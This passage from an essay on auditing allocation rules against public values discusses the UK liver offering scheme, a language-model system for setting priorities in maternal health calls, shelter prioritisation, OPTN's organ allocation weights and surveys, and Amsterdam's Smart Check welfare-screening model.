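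The developers used a five-year limit because they had no data for a longer period. A patient group had warned them in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Narayanan and colleagues point out that, in a 2024 paper, the developers listed the limit among the scheme's weaknesses without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could never score high enough, however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling showed a less absolute effect, but still a very large difference between patients whom doctors would consider equally sick. Many younger patients needed a severity score above 60, which indicates extreme illness, while some older patients could expect an offer below 49, the minimum for joining the list.

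### The defence, and what monitoring found

The scheme's defenders have a good argument. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant didn't get worse. More livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates evened out across ages. If fairness means that everyone on the list should face a similar risk of dying, this shift corrected an earlier disadvantage for older people. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, but they suspect that national sharing, which began at the same time, explains part of the improvement.

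This defence relies on the scheme's second aim, fewer deaths, while the critics rely on the first, more years of life. The official description presents the two together, as if a better match would deliver both, and doesn't specify which should take priority when they conflict. Someone could fully support the scheme's goals and still not know whether to be pleased that more livers were going to patients over 60.

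Later results on deaths are less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, compares patients who joined the list in different years. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, so in at least one period it was no better than before. The age mix of transplant recipients has changed significantly, even though the age mix of people joining the list has not. One-year survival after a transplant is about the same as before.

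*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) helped to expose another fault in the scheme. The formulas predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the fault arose because the developers had fitted separate formulas to two different groups of patients. A reader commenting on their essay objected that they had oversimplified, citing a reply by Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. In the reader's summary, young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify a lower priority for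 some of them, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record lengthens their predicted survival without a transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formulas in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. These changes altered which patients came first but left the stated goal the same, so asking people about the goal would not have shown what they thought of the changes.

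### Asking liver patients about the goal again

In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme and asked patients and their families for their views. To prepare them, the British Liver Trust gave them a table of arguments for and against need, utility and benefit. According to the table, benefit balances the other two goals, but some of the sickest patients might miss out and success would be hard to measure. The table didn't mention age, so a reader could have chosen benefit without learning that the scheme's way of calculating it strongly favoured older patients.

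Seven patient groups sent a joint reply, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties and thirties.) The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. They asked the health service to review the use of age, consider years of life gained beyond the first five and take account of quality of life during the wait. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, described being too ill to work or see friends.

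None of the three goals covers that experience, because all three are about how long people live. The groups could raise the experience because they wrote their own reply. Patients who could only rank the goals could not have objected that something was missing.

The review's draft report in September 2025 moved some way towards them. In *NLOS*, its response to the draft, PSC Support welcomed the proposals to use a need-based score that also includes quality of life, stop using age as an unadjusted factor and introduce an appeals process. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant reported in its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) that statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have. In December, the organisation's medical director, Manas (2025), reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford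 would lead the work of implementing it.

Replacing benefit with need may change less than expected, because the old score already measured mostly need. How the scheme treats age will probably matter more. PSC Support notes that some earlier changes to the scheme had still not taken effect more than five years after the responsible committees agreed them, so even a good decision about goals may take a long time to reach patients.

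### When a computer interprets the goal

In the liver scheme, statisticians took several years to turn a goal into a formula. A language model can now do this in minutes. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its staff can phone only some of them to encourage them to keep listening, and a computer system helps choose whom to call. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier versions of this system reduced the loss of listeners by about 30 per cent in real use. Those versions were designed for one fixed goal, but health workers' priorities change.

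Behari and colleagues therefore designed a system that accepts a priority in plain words:

1. A health worker types a request, such as giving priority to mothers with low incomes.
2. A language model writes several reward functions, which are formulas that give the allocation system points for each mother who keeps listening.
3. The computer works out whom to call under each formula and simulates the results by age, income and education.
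4. The language model picks the formula whose results best fit the request, and uses it as a starting point for another round.

Even a short request can be ambiguous. Suppose a worker asks for priority for low-income mothers and older mothers. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) shows that two different formulas fit a request of this kind. One multiplies the two conditions, so that only mothers who are both poor and older earn points. The other adds them, so that meeting either condition earns one point and meeting both earns two. A young mother with a low income earns no points under the first formula and one under the second.

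The request can also affect people it doesn't mention. When Verma and colleagues asked Behari's system to prioritise low-income mothers, those mothers benefited, but highly educated mothers lost out. Some loss is unavoidable when the number of calls is fixed, but the worker hadn't mentioned education and might not have known about the effect. In other tests with two priorities, the system chose a formula that greatly helped one of the named groups and harmed the other.

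Verma and colleagues tested whether adding a sentence asking the system to leave other groups alone would reduce side effects, using simulations with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. They measured side effects by how much benefit would have to move between groups, and how far, to restore the original distribution. The extra sentence reduced side effects only from 0.302 to 0.276, and the gain for the priority groups fell from 6.8 per cent to roughly zero.

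Their own system works better because the language model doesn't make the final choice. The system simulates every candidate formula, scores the results separately for each part of the request and combines the scores in a way the user chooses, such as adding them up or using only the lowest. With this step and the same extra request, side effects fell from 0.316 to 0.099, and the named groups still gained about 15 per cent.

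Both studies used only simulations and a language model from 2023, and Verma and colleagues had to invent the effect of a call on each mother because the charity had too few records. Newer models would probably follow the extra sentence more faithfully. But a request to help low-income mothers doesn't specify how much other mothers may lose, so even with a better model, someone has to look at the results and decide.

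### What a priority means when there is less to share

The effect of a stated priority also depends on supply. Suppose a shelter service puts families first, and 100 people in families and 100 single adults apply. With 150 places, every family member gets one and so do half of the single adults. With 100 places, every family member still gets one and the single adults get none. A resident who supported "families first" when there were 150 places has approved a rule that shuts out all single adults when there are only 100.

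A service could instead divide its places by weights, such as 70 per cent for families and 30 per cent for single adults. With 100 places, 70 go to family members and 30 to single adults. With 50 places, 35 and 15 do. Everyone's chances fall, but a family member remains 2.3 times as likely to get a place as a single adult.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse both systems and apply them to shelter figures from a large North American city. When the rule distinguishes only between families and single adults, refugees benefit because they are more likely to be in families. If there is housing for only 5 per cent of the shelter population and families come strictly first, 5.5 per cent of refugees get it, compared with 4.4 per cent of non-refugees. The gap is about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance is 26 per cent higher. With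 the 70 and 30 weights, a refugee's chance is 13 per cent higher.

Moon and Guha argue that officials will look at the one point and consider the rule acceptable, while people waiting for housing will notice the 26 per cent. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by asking people in shelters which figure matches their experience. They also warn that strict ranking can produce very large relative gaps when resources are scarce. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get help, the first group is 40 times as likely to receive it, and adding one percentage point to each group's rate cuts that ratio to about 20.

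That danger mainly affects groups with hardly any members in the top category. In the shelter example, the relative gap stays at 26 per cent however few places there are, because both refugees and non-refugees include families. Before asking people to approve a priority, an agency should therefore work out who is in the top category and what the rule would do in a year with much less money.

### Showing policymakers the results

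If stated goals leave out so much, the natural alternative is to show people what each version of a rule would do. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) did this with 13 people who influence housing policy in Los Angeles, two of whom had been homeless. The city had more than 75,000 people living without shelter and about 22,000 permanent homes in its housing system, most already occupied.

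The researchers showed them two computer-designed rules. One gave supportive housing to the same share of people in each racial group, and the other aimed for the same share of each group to leave homelessness permanently. Either rule would have helped about 300 more people leave homelessness than past practice had. A rule is very unlikely to achieve both kinds of equality at once.

Suppose there are 100 homes for two groups of 100 people each. In group J, 80 per cent succeed with a home and 40 per cent without one. In group K, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. If each group gets 50 homes, 60 people succeed in J and 40 in K. To equalise success, the agency must give 25 homes to J and 75 to K, and then 50 people succeed in each. Either way, 100 people succeed overall, so we can't use the total to decide which rule is better.

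The policymakers generally liked the gains in equity but disagreed about which kind of equality to choose. One felt more comfortable with equal shares of housing because the forecasts of success came from past records, and groups that had received little help before might lose out again. Another objected to equal shares because not everyone needs permanent supportive housing. The choice matters in Los Angeles, where a public committee had found that Black residents received this housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other residents but returned to homelessness much more often.

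The first objection was as much about evidence as about values. Several participants distrusted the city's data, and one said staff often record a person as housed without tracking whether the placement worked out. Someone may therefore prefer equal success in principle and still vote against a rule forecast to achieve it. An auditor who recorded only the vote would misread that person's values, so such a study needs to ask people how much they trust the forecasts.

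Showing people results revealed but did not resolve a disagreement that a general question about racial equity would probably have hidden. It also gave them something specific to object to, which the liver patients didn't have when they chose between need, utility and benefit. That is a strong reason to base an audit mainly on results and use individual cases as a check. For the new liver score, NHS Blood and Transplant could show patients how many people in each age group would receive a liver, die waiting or wait more than two years under each draft. It could then show them pairs of patients whom the drafts rank differently and ask whether they still prefer the same draft.

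## The case for audit by the authority that runs the allocation

Asking patients to compare draft rules by their results requires past records, a simulator and the power to adopt the draft they prefer. Outsiders can sometimes get the records and the simulator, but only the authority that runs the allocation can adopt a draft. For example, a researcher who finds that a rule counts distance too heavily can publish that finding but can't change the weight.

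OPTN runs organ allocation in the United States, and federal regulations already set its goals. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* explains that these regulations require allocation policies to be equitable and promote efficient placement. They also forbid policies based on where a candidate lives, except to the extent that the other requirements make that necessary. Because the regulations set the standard, anyone can hold OPTN to it, whereas an outside auditor has to choose a standard and persuade people to accept it.

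Clinical knowledge also matters in an audit. In 2022 OPTN asked how much a short journey should count in allocating pancreases. In comments reprinted in *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (White, 2022), several respondents said it depends on the donor, because a pancreas from an older donor, or from one whose heart has stopped, is hard to place and tolerates little delay. Someone who gives distance no weight may not realise that a long journey could cause such an organ to go to waste.

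OPTN also has the records. For lungs alone, its staff could analyse more than 6,000 matches with thousands of candidates in each, according to *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* by UNOS, the contractor that ran the network's operations for decades. A survey of the public could not reconstruct who was passed over for each of those lungs.

### From tiers to a composite score

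Before 2023, OPTN sorted lung candidates into tiers, and distance came before medical urgency. A candidate just over 250 nautical miles from the donor hospital could stay behind less sick candidates within that distance, however ill that candidate became. In 2018, OPTN's board had approved continuous distribution for all organs, which replaces the tiers with a single composite score that ranks every candidate.

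OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys & Pancreata Request for Feedback* defines the parts of the composite score. An attribute is a criterion, such as medical urgency. A rating scale determines how much preference, from 0 to 1, a candidate gets within an attribute. The composite score is the weighted sum of these ratings. Under the 2023 lung weights, an adult who rates 0.6 on urgency, 0.8 on expected survival, 0.2 on difficulty of matching and 0.9 on closeness gets 15 + 20 + 3 + 9 = 47 points out of 100.

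James Alcorn, a policy strategist at UNOS, described the aim as separating clinical decisions from ethical ones. Clinical data would shape the rating scales, and people's values would set the weights. The separation isn't complete, because a scale can also contain a value judgement. For example, if closeness has a weight of 10, a candidate 700 miles away is hardly hurt when the scale leaves them nearly all the closeness points, but is hurt a good deal when it takes away three quarters of them. The comparison exercises covered only the weights, although in 2022 OPTN also invited comments on the shapes of the kidney and pancreas scales.

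### How comparisons become weights

OPTN found the weights using the *analytic hierarchy process*, a method from the 1970s in which people compare attributes two at a time. They say which one matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose someone says that urgency beats survival 3 to 1 and distance 5 to 1, and that survival beats distance 2 to 1. A common way to get weights is to take each attribute's geometric mean, counting 1 for the comparison with itself:

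- urgency: (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) = 2.47
- survival: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 0.87
- distance: (1/5 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.46

These add up to 3.80, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12.

Two of the comparisons would have been enough to determine the weights. If urgency beats survival 3 to 1 and survival beats distance 2 to 1, urgency should beat distance 6 to 1, but this person said 5 to 1. The third comparison shows how consistent people are, and the averaging spreads the discrepancy over all three weights. The lung exercise had six attributes, which make 15 pairs, although five well-chosen pairs would have been enough.

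UNOS's staff say they preferred this method to others because a patient's or donor's family can use it. It is also quick, taking the average lung participant eight minutes, or about half a minute per comparison. But "three times as important" has no clear meaning until people know how much urgency they are trading for how much survival, which is the problem of units again. The 2022 exercises tried to fix this by describing types of patient, such as "a very nearby candidate". Four days after opening the exercises, OPTN revised that description to explain that the other candidate was a very long flight away. People who had already answered may have imagined a much shorter trip.

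Some respondents objected to the pairs themselves. One lung participant wrote that urgency and survival shouldn't be alternatives, because what matters is the difference between survival with a transplant and survival without one. A pancreas participant called priority for past living donors unrealistic, since people who need a pancreas have diabetes and are unlikely to have donated a kidney. The method cannot take such objections into account, but OPTN published them beside the results.

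### Who took part

OPTN ran the lung exercise in 2020 and the kidney and pancreas exercises together in early 2022. The lung figures come from *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020), the kidney figures from *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022), and the pancreas figures from White.

| | Lung, 2020 | Kidney, 2022 | Pancreas, 2022 |
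|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 196 | 431 | 390 |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| Patients | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| Ranked most important | Access for children | Medical urgency | Patients who are hard to match |
| Ranked least important | Placement efficiency | Placement efficiency | Placement efficiency |

Most of the "patients" had already received an organ or were relatives of someone who had, so people still waiting for one were a small minority. All three reports warn committees that the exercise is not a public opinion survey.

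The groups in the lung exercise disagreed in ways that fit their jobs. Hospital professionals were the only group to put medical urgency first. Staff of the organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and have to place them, gave placement efficiency more weight than any other group did. They also put past living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. When participants divided 100 points between urgency on the waiting list and survival after the transplant, the general public gave survival 64 and hospital professionals gave it 44, compared with 33 under the rule then in force.

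### Whose average?

With such a mix of participants, the way OPTN combines their answers can decide the result. Suppose 75 professionals each give years of life a weight of 0.6 relative to waiting time, and 15 patients each give it 0.3. Pooling all 90 answers gives (75 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.3)/90 = 0.55, while counting the two groups equally gives 0.45. No participant chose either number. In the earlier example of two candidates for one organ, candidate A wins at any weight above 0.5 and candidate B at any weight below it, so pooling gives the organ to A and counting the groups equally gives it to B.

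OPTN published both versions, and White acknowledges that the pooled result skews towards hospital professionals. But equal weighting gives professionals two thirds of the total weight however many patients take part, because they make up four of OPTN's six groups (hospital staff, procurement staff, tissue-matching laboratories and other medical or research staff). In the lung exercise, equal weighting cut the patients' share from 31 per cent to one sixth. In the kidney exercise, the "general public" was 1 per cent of participants, roughly four people, and equal weighting made each of them count about 65 times as much as a hospital professional.

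There is also no natural set of groups. If OPTN had counted candidates, recipients and relatives separately, patients would have made up three of eight groups instead of one of six. Whoever chooses the groups has considerable influence over the result, and here the authority chose them.

An average can also hide a conflict. If half of a group says urgency is 9 times as important as survival and the other half says the reverse, the geometric mean is √(9 × 1/9) = 1, which means "equally important". Something similar happened with lungs, where both patients and hospital professionals included people with extreme views on each side of that comparison, but the averages leaned only moderately to one side.

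### What the lung committee did with the answers

OPTN also worked out how much weight its old lung rule had implicitly given to each factor. Its analysts fitted the weights to past rankings, much as Björkegren and colleagues did for the Mexican cash grants. Proximity had a weight of 81 per cent. Alcorn recalled that many people were shocked, because nobody had put a number on it before.

The figure of 81 compares a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, a distance that may be infeasible. If every mile counted the same, a difference of 1,000 miles would be worth 81 × 1,000/4,415, or about 18, against 19 for all the other attributes together. Proximity would then make up about half of the total and still be the largest factor, as Alcorn reports it was at more realistic distances.

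The lung committee did the exercise in August 2020, saw the community's results and the analysis of the old rule, and did it again in October. The table gives all the weights in per cent, counting each group of respondents equally. The committee's October figure for past living donors is 100 minus the sum of the other five.

| | Old rule, implied | Committee, August | Respondents | Committee, October | Rule from 2023 | Rule in 2026 |
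|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27.7 | 17.9 | 28.5 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 9.9 | 19.4 | 12.9 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Children | 4 | 25.5 | 22.3 | 31.6 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Hard to match | 5 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Distance | 81 | 9 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 10 | 15 |
| Past living donors | – | 9 | 11 | about 3 | 5 | 4.7 |

After the committee saw the respondents' answers, the total gap between its weights and theirs grew from about 27 points in August to about 38 in October. The committee moved closer to the respondents on survival and on patients who are hard to match, but further away on the other four attributes. If the answers had persuaded the committee, the gap should have shrunk. Members evidently learned something between the two rounds, but they didn't simply move towards the public.

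The final 2023 rule is the best evidence that consultation changed a weight. In October the committee still gave urgency 2.2 times the weight of survival, close to the old ratio of 2 to 1. Respondents had weighted the two almost equally, and the final rule weights them equally. Participants had also complained that the exercise asked only about one-year survival after a transplant, and the final rule uses five-year survival.

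The match is suggestive, but simulations were also influencing the committee's work. Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of the composite score on data from 2018 and 2019. Deaths on the waiting list fell by 36 to 47 per cent in all six, and equal weights on urgency and survival led to more transplants for the people likely to live longest afterwards. Someone could have chosen equal weights for that reason without seeing the survey.

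Simulation looks like the better explanation for the rise in the weight on distance from the committee's 6.3 per cent to 10 per cent. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) reports that a weight of 10 per cent produced the least variation in transplant rates between regions. Lowering the weight reduced deaths, but by less below 10 per cent than above it. Ten per cent was also almost exactly what respondents wanted.

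### Criticism from inside

An authority can examine itself honestly if it assigns some of its own people to disagree. OPTN's Patient Affairs Committee discussed the kidney and pancreas results in March 2022, and OPTN (2022) published a summary. One member noticed that the general public had favoured children, past donors and waiting time, and suggested that this was because these were easier to understand than the clinical attributes. Another had struggled to rate waiting time because the concept seemed oversimplified.

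Members agreed that their committee didn't represent people on the kidney waiting list and that OPTN needed to keep asking those people directly. They also asked to repeat the exercise because they expected the discussion to change their rankings. That casts some doubt on the first answers of everyone else, few of whom can have had a similar discussion.

In its white paper on continuous distribution, the network's Ethics Committee objected that OPTN had collected views largely from professionals, plus some highly engaged patients and donor families. Surgeons' knowledge of lung failure doesn't make them experts on how much a child's claim should count against an adult's. The committee also warned that an authority that starts from its existing rule will tend to carry over any bias in it.

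It suggested that decision-makers first state the results they want, for instance the fewest deaths on the waiting list without longer journeys or wider gaps between blood types. A computer would then find the weights that come closest to producing them, and a simulation would check for side effects. The lung committee used this approach alongside the survey. The approach suits an authority well because it needs the network's data. It also lets people who care about results take part without guessing what a weight of 10 per cent will do, though it doesn't settle who chooses the results.

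### The emergency change

The board's vote in November 2025 to raise the weight on distance shows how much these internal checks can do. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, was worried about organs going to people out of sequence. Its representative told the lung committee that this had affected one in five organs in the previous year and about 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list. That is a serious argument, because weights cannot make allocation reflect anybody's values if staff skip the list.

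The committee met on 17 November to consider three ways of giving distance more influence, and OPTN (2025) published the minutes. In simulations of the option the board later chose, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, and the median number of transplant centres represented in the first 25 places on the list fell from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error.

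Members doubted that distance was the cause. One pointed out that centres get an hour to reply to the first notification and then half an hour for each candidate, so the first 20 places can take 11 hours wherever the hospitals are. Others noted that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs was already falling. All 12 members who voted wanted no change until OPTN had monitored the trend for longer. When asked what they would choose if the board insisted on acting, nine picked a weight of 15 per cent with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained.

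Three days later the board adopted that fallback by 30 votes to 2, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). The board overruled a unanimous committee, but it chose the version the committee considered least harmful, and its members knew the objections when they voted.

An invented pair shows what five percentage points can do. A nearby candidate has 50 points for everything except distance and the full 10 for distance, making 60. A distant candidate has 59 and 2, making 61, and gets the lungs. Under the new weights every other attribute shrinks by a factor of 85/90, and distance counts one and a half times as much. The nearby candidate now has 47.2 + 15 = 62.2 and the distant one 55.7 + 3 = 58.7. To overcome the same distance, a candidate used to need a lead of 8 points on everything else and now needs 12.7 of the old points, which is half of all that urgency could earn. (The board changed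 the distance scale as well, so real cases will differ.)

Distance is also the attribute that respondents ranked last in all three exercises. An auditor who compared the 2026 rule with those answers would have to report that the rule had moved away from them. Respondents might accept a higher weight on distance if they knew how often organs were allocated out of sequence, but OPTN didn't ask them that before the change.

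### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The new lung weights were in force by May 2026. Under the board's resolution, they expire 12 months after taking effect, in spring 2027, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them. OPTN took comments until 3 July. On 6 November the board approved two policies on donor safety and donor families, but a final vote on lungs does not appear in OPTN's announcements of that day's decisions.

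Kidneys, pancreases and hearts are still allocated under older rules. A plan for hearts had reached public comment in 2024, as the *OPTN Comment Library* of the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) shows. Then HRSA told OPTN to stop developing continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*. That work was unfinished in August 2026, when the board was preparing a policy on out-of-sequence offers for public comment in September, according to its agenda (OPTN, 2026). The 2022 exercises were meant to lead to proposals in 2023, but more than four years after 431 people compared kidney attributes, their answers haven't set any of the weights in a working rule.

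### Marking its own work

The obvious objection is that OPTN writes the rule, designs the survey, defines the groups, chooses which simulations to run, and then decides whether the result is good enough. Its members include the hospitals that gain or lose organs when a weight changes. Even if everyone involved is honest, they have reasons not to conclude that a rule they spent years on was a mistake.

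OPTN's defenders can reply that outsiders do scrutinise its work. It has to invite public comment, it publishes its monitoring, and a federal agency supervises it under rules that others can invoke. Most of the evidence against the emergency change comes from OPTN's own published minutes, which counts in its favour because few welfare offices publish their experts' advice against a decision.

Public comment is weakest when it comes late, as it did for the lung weights, which changed before the comment period began. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups were still asking whether there would be a comment period and when the change would take effect. Many of the eventual comments opposed the change. ISHLT (2026) objected that OPTN had acted before finishing simulations the lung committee had requested, and that the problem had largely resolved itself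 by the time of the vote. LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, was more sympathetic, writing on OPTN's comment page that it supported efforts to protect the integrity of allocation and remove unnecessary barriers to placing organs. Comments can still affect the final vote, but since spring 2026 patients have been gaining and losing offers under the new weights.

Monitoring has worked reasonably well for the 2023 rule. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early results, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, in line with the simulations. But HRSA's representative told the lung committee that the benefits were unclear because other things had changed too. If the agency and the committee can't agree about a large improvement, they will find it even harder to agree about a small harm.

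At the same meeting, the agency's representative expected useful data on a new weight within about two months. A representative of the registry that analyses the network's data replied that deaths on the lung list are too rare to show a significant change so soon. Suppose 400 very short candidates would normally have 20 deaths in a year, and the new weight raises their risk by a quarter. Deaths would rise from 20 to 25, but chance alone often moves such a count by 4 or 5. OPTN could monitor this group for a year and still not know whether the new weight had harmed them. The registry's representative also pointed out that some patients may survive the longer wait but reach the operation in much worse condition, and a count of deaths would miss them.

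Legal review rules out some weights but doesn't choose among the rest. According to Alcorn's report, the governing law and ethical principles call for a balance between equity and the total benefit from organs, but don't require an exact half-and-half split. Either 10 or 15 per cent could be a lawful weight on distance. Opponents do have a legal argument, which ISHLT based on the requirement that a candidate's place of residence should matter as little as possible. But HRSA, the supervisor, would have to act on that argument, and it had pressed for action on out-of-sequence allocation and told the committee that legal liability was already diverting money from patients. HRSA therefore has its own stake in the outcome, so its supervision is better than none but not independent.

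An authority can also lose the resources it needs to audit itself. UNOS's contract ended in December 2025, and in June 2026 HRSA (2026) was still looking for a company to support the committees. It promised that, until it found one, the committees could meet when the board needed them for a critical matter. That is not enough support for a committee that wants to investigate something the board would rather leave alone.

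OPTN's patients, ethicists and lung specialists all documented real weaknesses, so the authority could detect problems in its own rules. But it had no obligation to act on them. ISHLT has asked for clear standards of evidence for emergency changes, and for OPTN to finish and publish the missing simulations before the board decides whether to keep the new weights. The board could also commit in advance to going back to 10 per cent if a specified result occurs, such as a given fall in transplants for short candidates or those with blood type O.

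## The case for judgement by the people affected

OPTN's patient committee could criticise a survey, but it couldn't make the board act on the criticism. Some researchers and campaigners think the people who live with a rule's decisions should judge the rule themselves, and not only supply answers and comments for others to use. They argue that affected people have relevant knowledge and that their consent is needed.

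People who live with a rule notice harms that its designers miss. One US county ranks homeless people for housing partly by how likely they are to need emergency or psychiatric care. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) spoke to a formerly homeless man who had gone to hospital in pain and left after staff searched him three times. People who avoid hospitals for reasons like this can look healthier on record than people who stay for treatment. A county worker described a similar case where someone who visits the emergency room every week stops going because they have moved into a tent. A model could forecast hospital visits perfectly and still rank these people too low, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. In *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing (2026) argues that a digital welfare state cannot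 be just unless governments build citizens' experience into the design, use and evaluation of its technology.

The argument from consent is about authority. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it, and note that democracies seek this support by asking for people's input, often through elections. A city usually has only one welfare office, so applying there doesn't show that a person accepts its rules. Predicting applicants' views isn't the same as getting their consent either. Officials might learn a value function that correctly forecasts every applicant's answers, then adopt the rule it favours. The applicants would get the rule they want, but they would have had no chance to refuse it and no way to withdraw their support if it worked badly.

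Consent has to come from a group and apply to the rule rather than to every decision, because a patient who goes without an organ may well object. Ideally, the group gives it before people know whom the rule will favour. Someone must then decide who belongs to the group and what it can do if it disagrees.

### Consultation, veto and control

In a consultation, the authority asks people for their views and then makes the decision itself. A veto lets people stop a rule, but not write a better one. People who run the audit choose the standard and the tests, see the records, and publish the findings.

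A panel can have one of these powers without the others. If it has a veto but no access to records, it has to rely on what the authority tells it, and if it runs the audit but has no veto, a rule may take effect even after the panel proves it harmful. Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications by computer shows what a panel can achieve when it has neither power.

### How Smart Check worked

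Smart Check allocated investigations rather than a good, by picking out welfare applications for staff to examine more closely. The city trained it on past cases, not on stated values, so there was no learned value function to compare with anyone's answers. But the people it would investigate were also affected, and they had a council that advised the city.

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share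 of real errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 data points, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It added up the contributions from individual data points, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid indirect signs of ethnicity such as postcodes.

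The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The model therefore learned from a group in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

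### Choosing which errors to equalise

In 2022 the city tried the first version on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives the results by nationality. A "wrong flag" is a flag on an application that didn't need investigation.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
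| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated applicants without Dutch nationality worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all four measures if applications from one group really need investigation more often.

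The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Staff corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that hadn't needed it.

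The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of mistaken flags grew, as did an existing bias against full-time parents. The city told the journalists that its own bias analysis hadn't covered whether applicants had children. An audit run by welfare recipients might well have included this, since one long-serving member of their council had helped to found a group for women on welfare.

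### What the council objected to

The Participation Council consisted of up to 15 welfare clients and representatives of client organisations. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led them to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

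According to a case description on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of risk. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate, and it objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

A bias test can help to assess the complaint about discrimination, but not the others. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 30 of the applications are fraudulent, about the 3 per cent rate in the council's letter. A model catches 24 of the 30 and wrongly flags 97 honest applicants, so it sends about four honest people to the investigators for every fraud it finds. If it wrongly flags 9.7 per cent of every group, it passes the city's test, and it would also pass if it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of every group. The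 test only compares groups with each other, so it can't answer the council's question of whether anyone should bear this burden.

The city had a reasonable reply. Caseworkers were already sending honest people to the investigators, and the model was supposed to send fewer. It also looked for innocent mistakes that could later leave someone in debt, so the fraud rate alone understates the possible benefit. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system. Even if he was right, that doesn't answer the council's point about proportionality.

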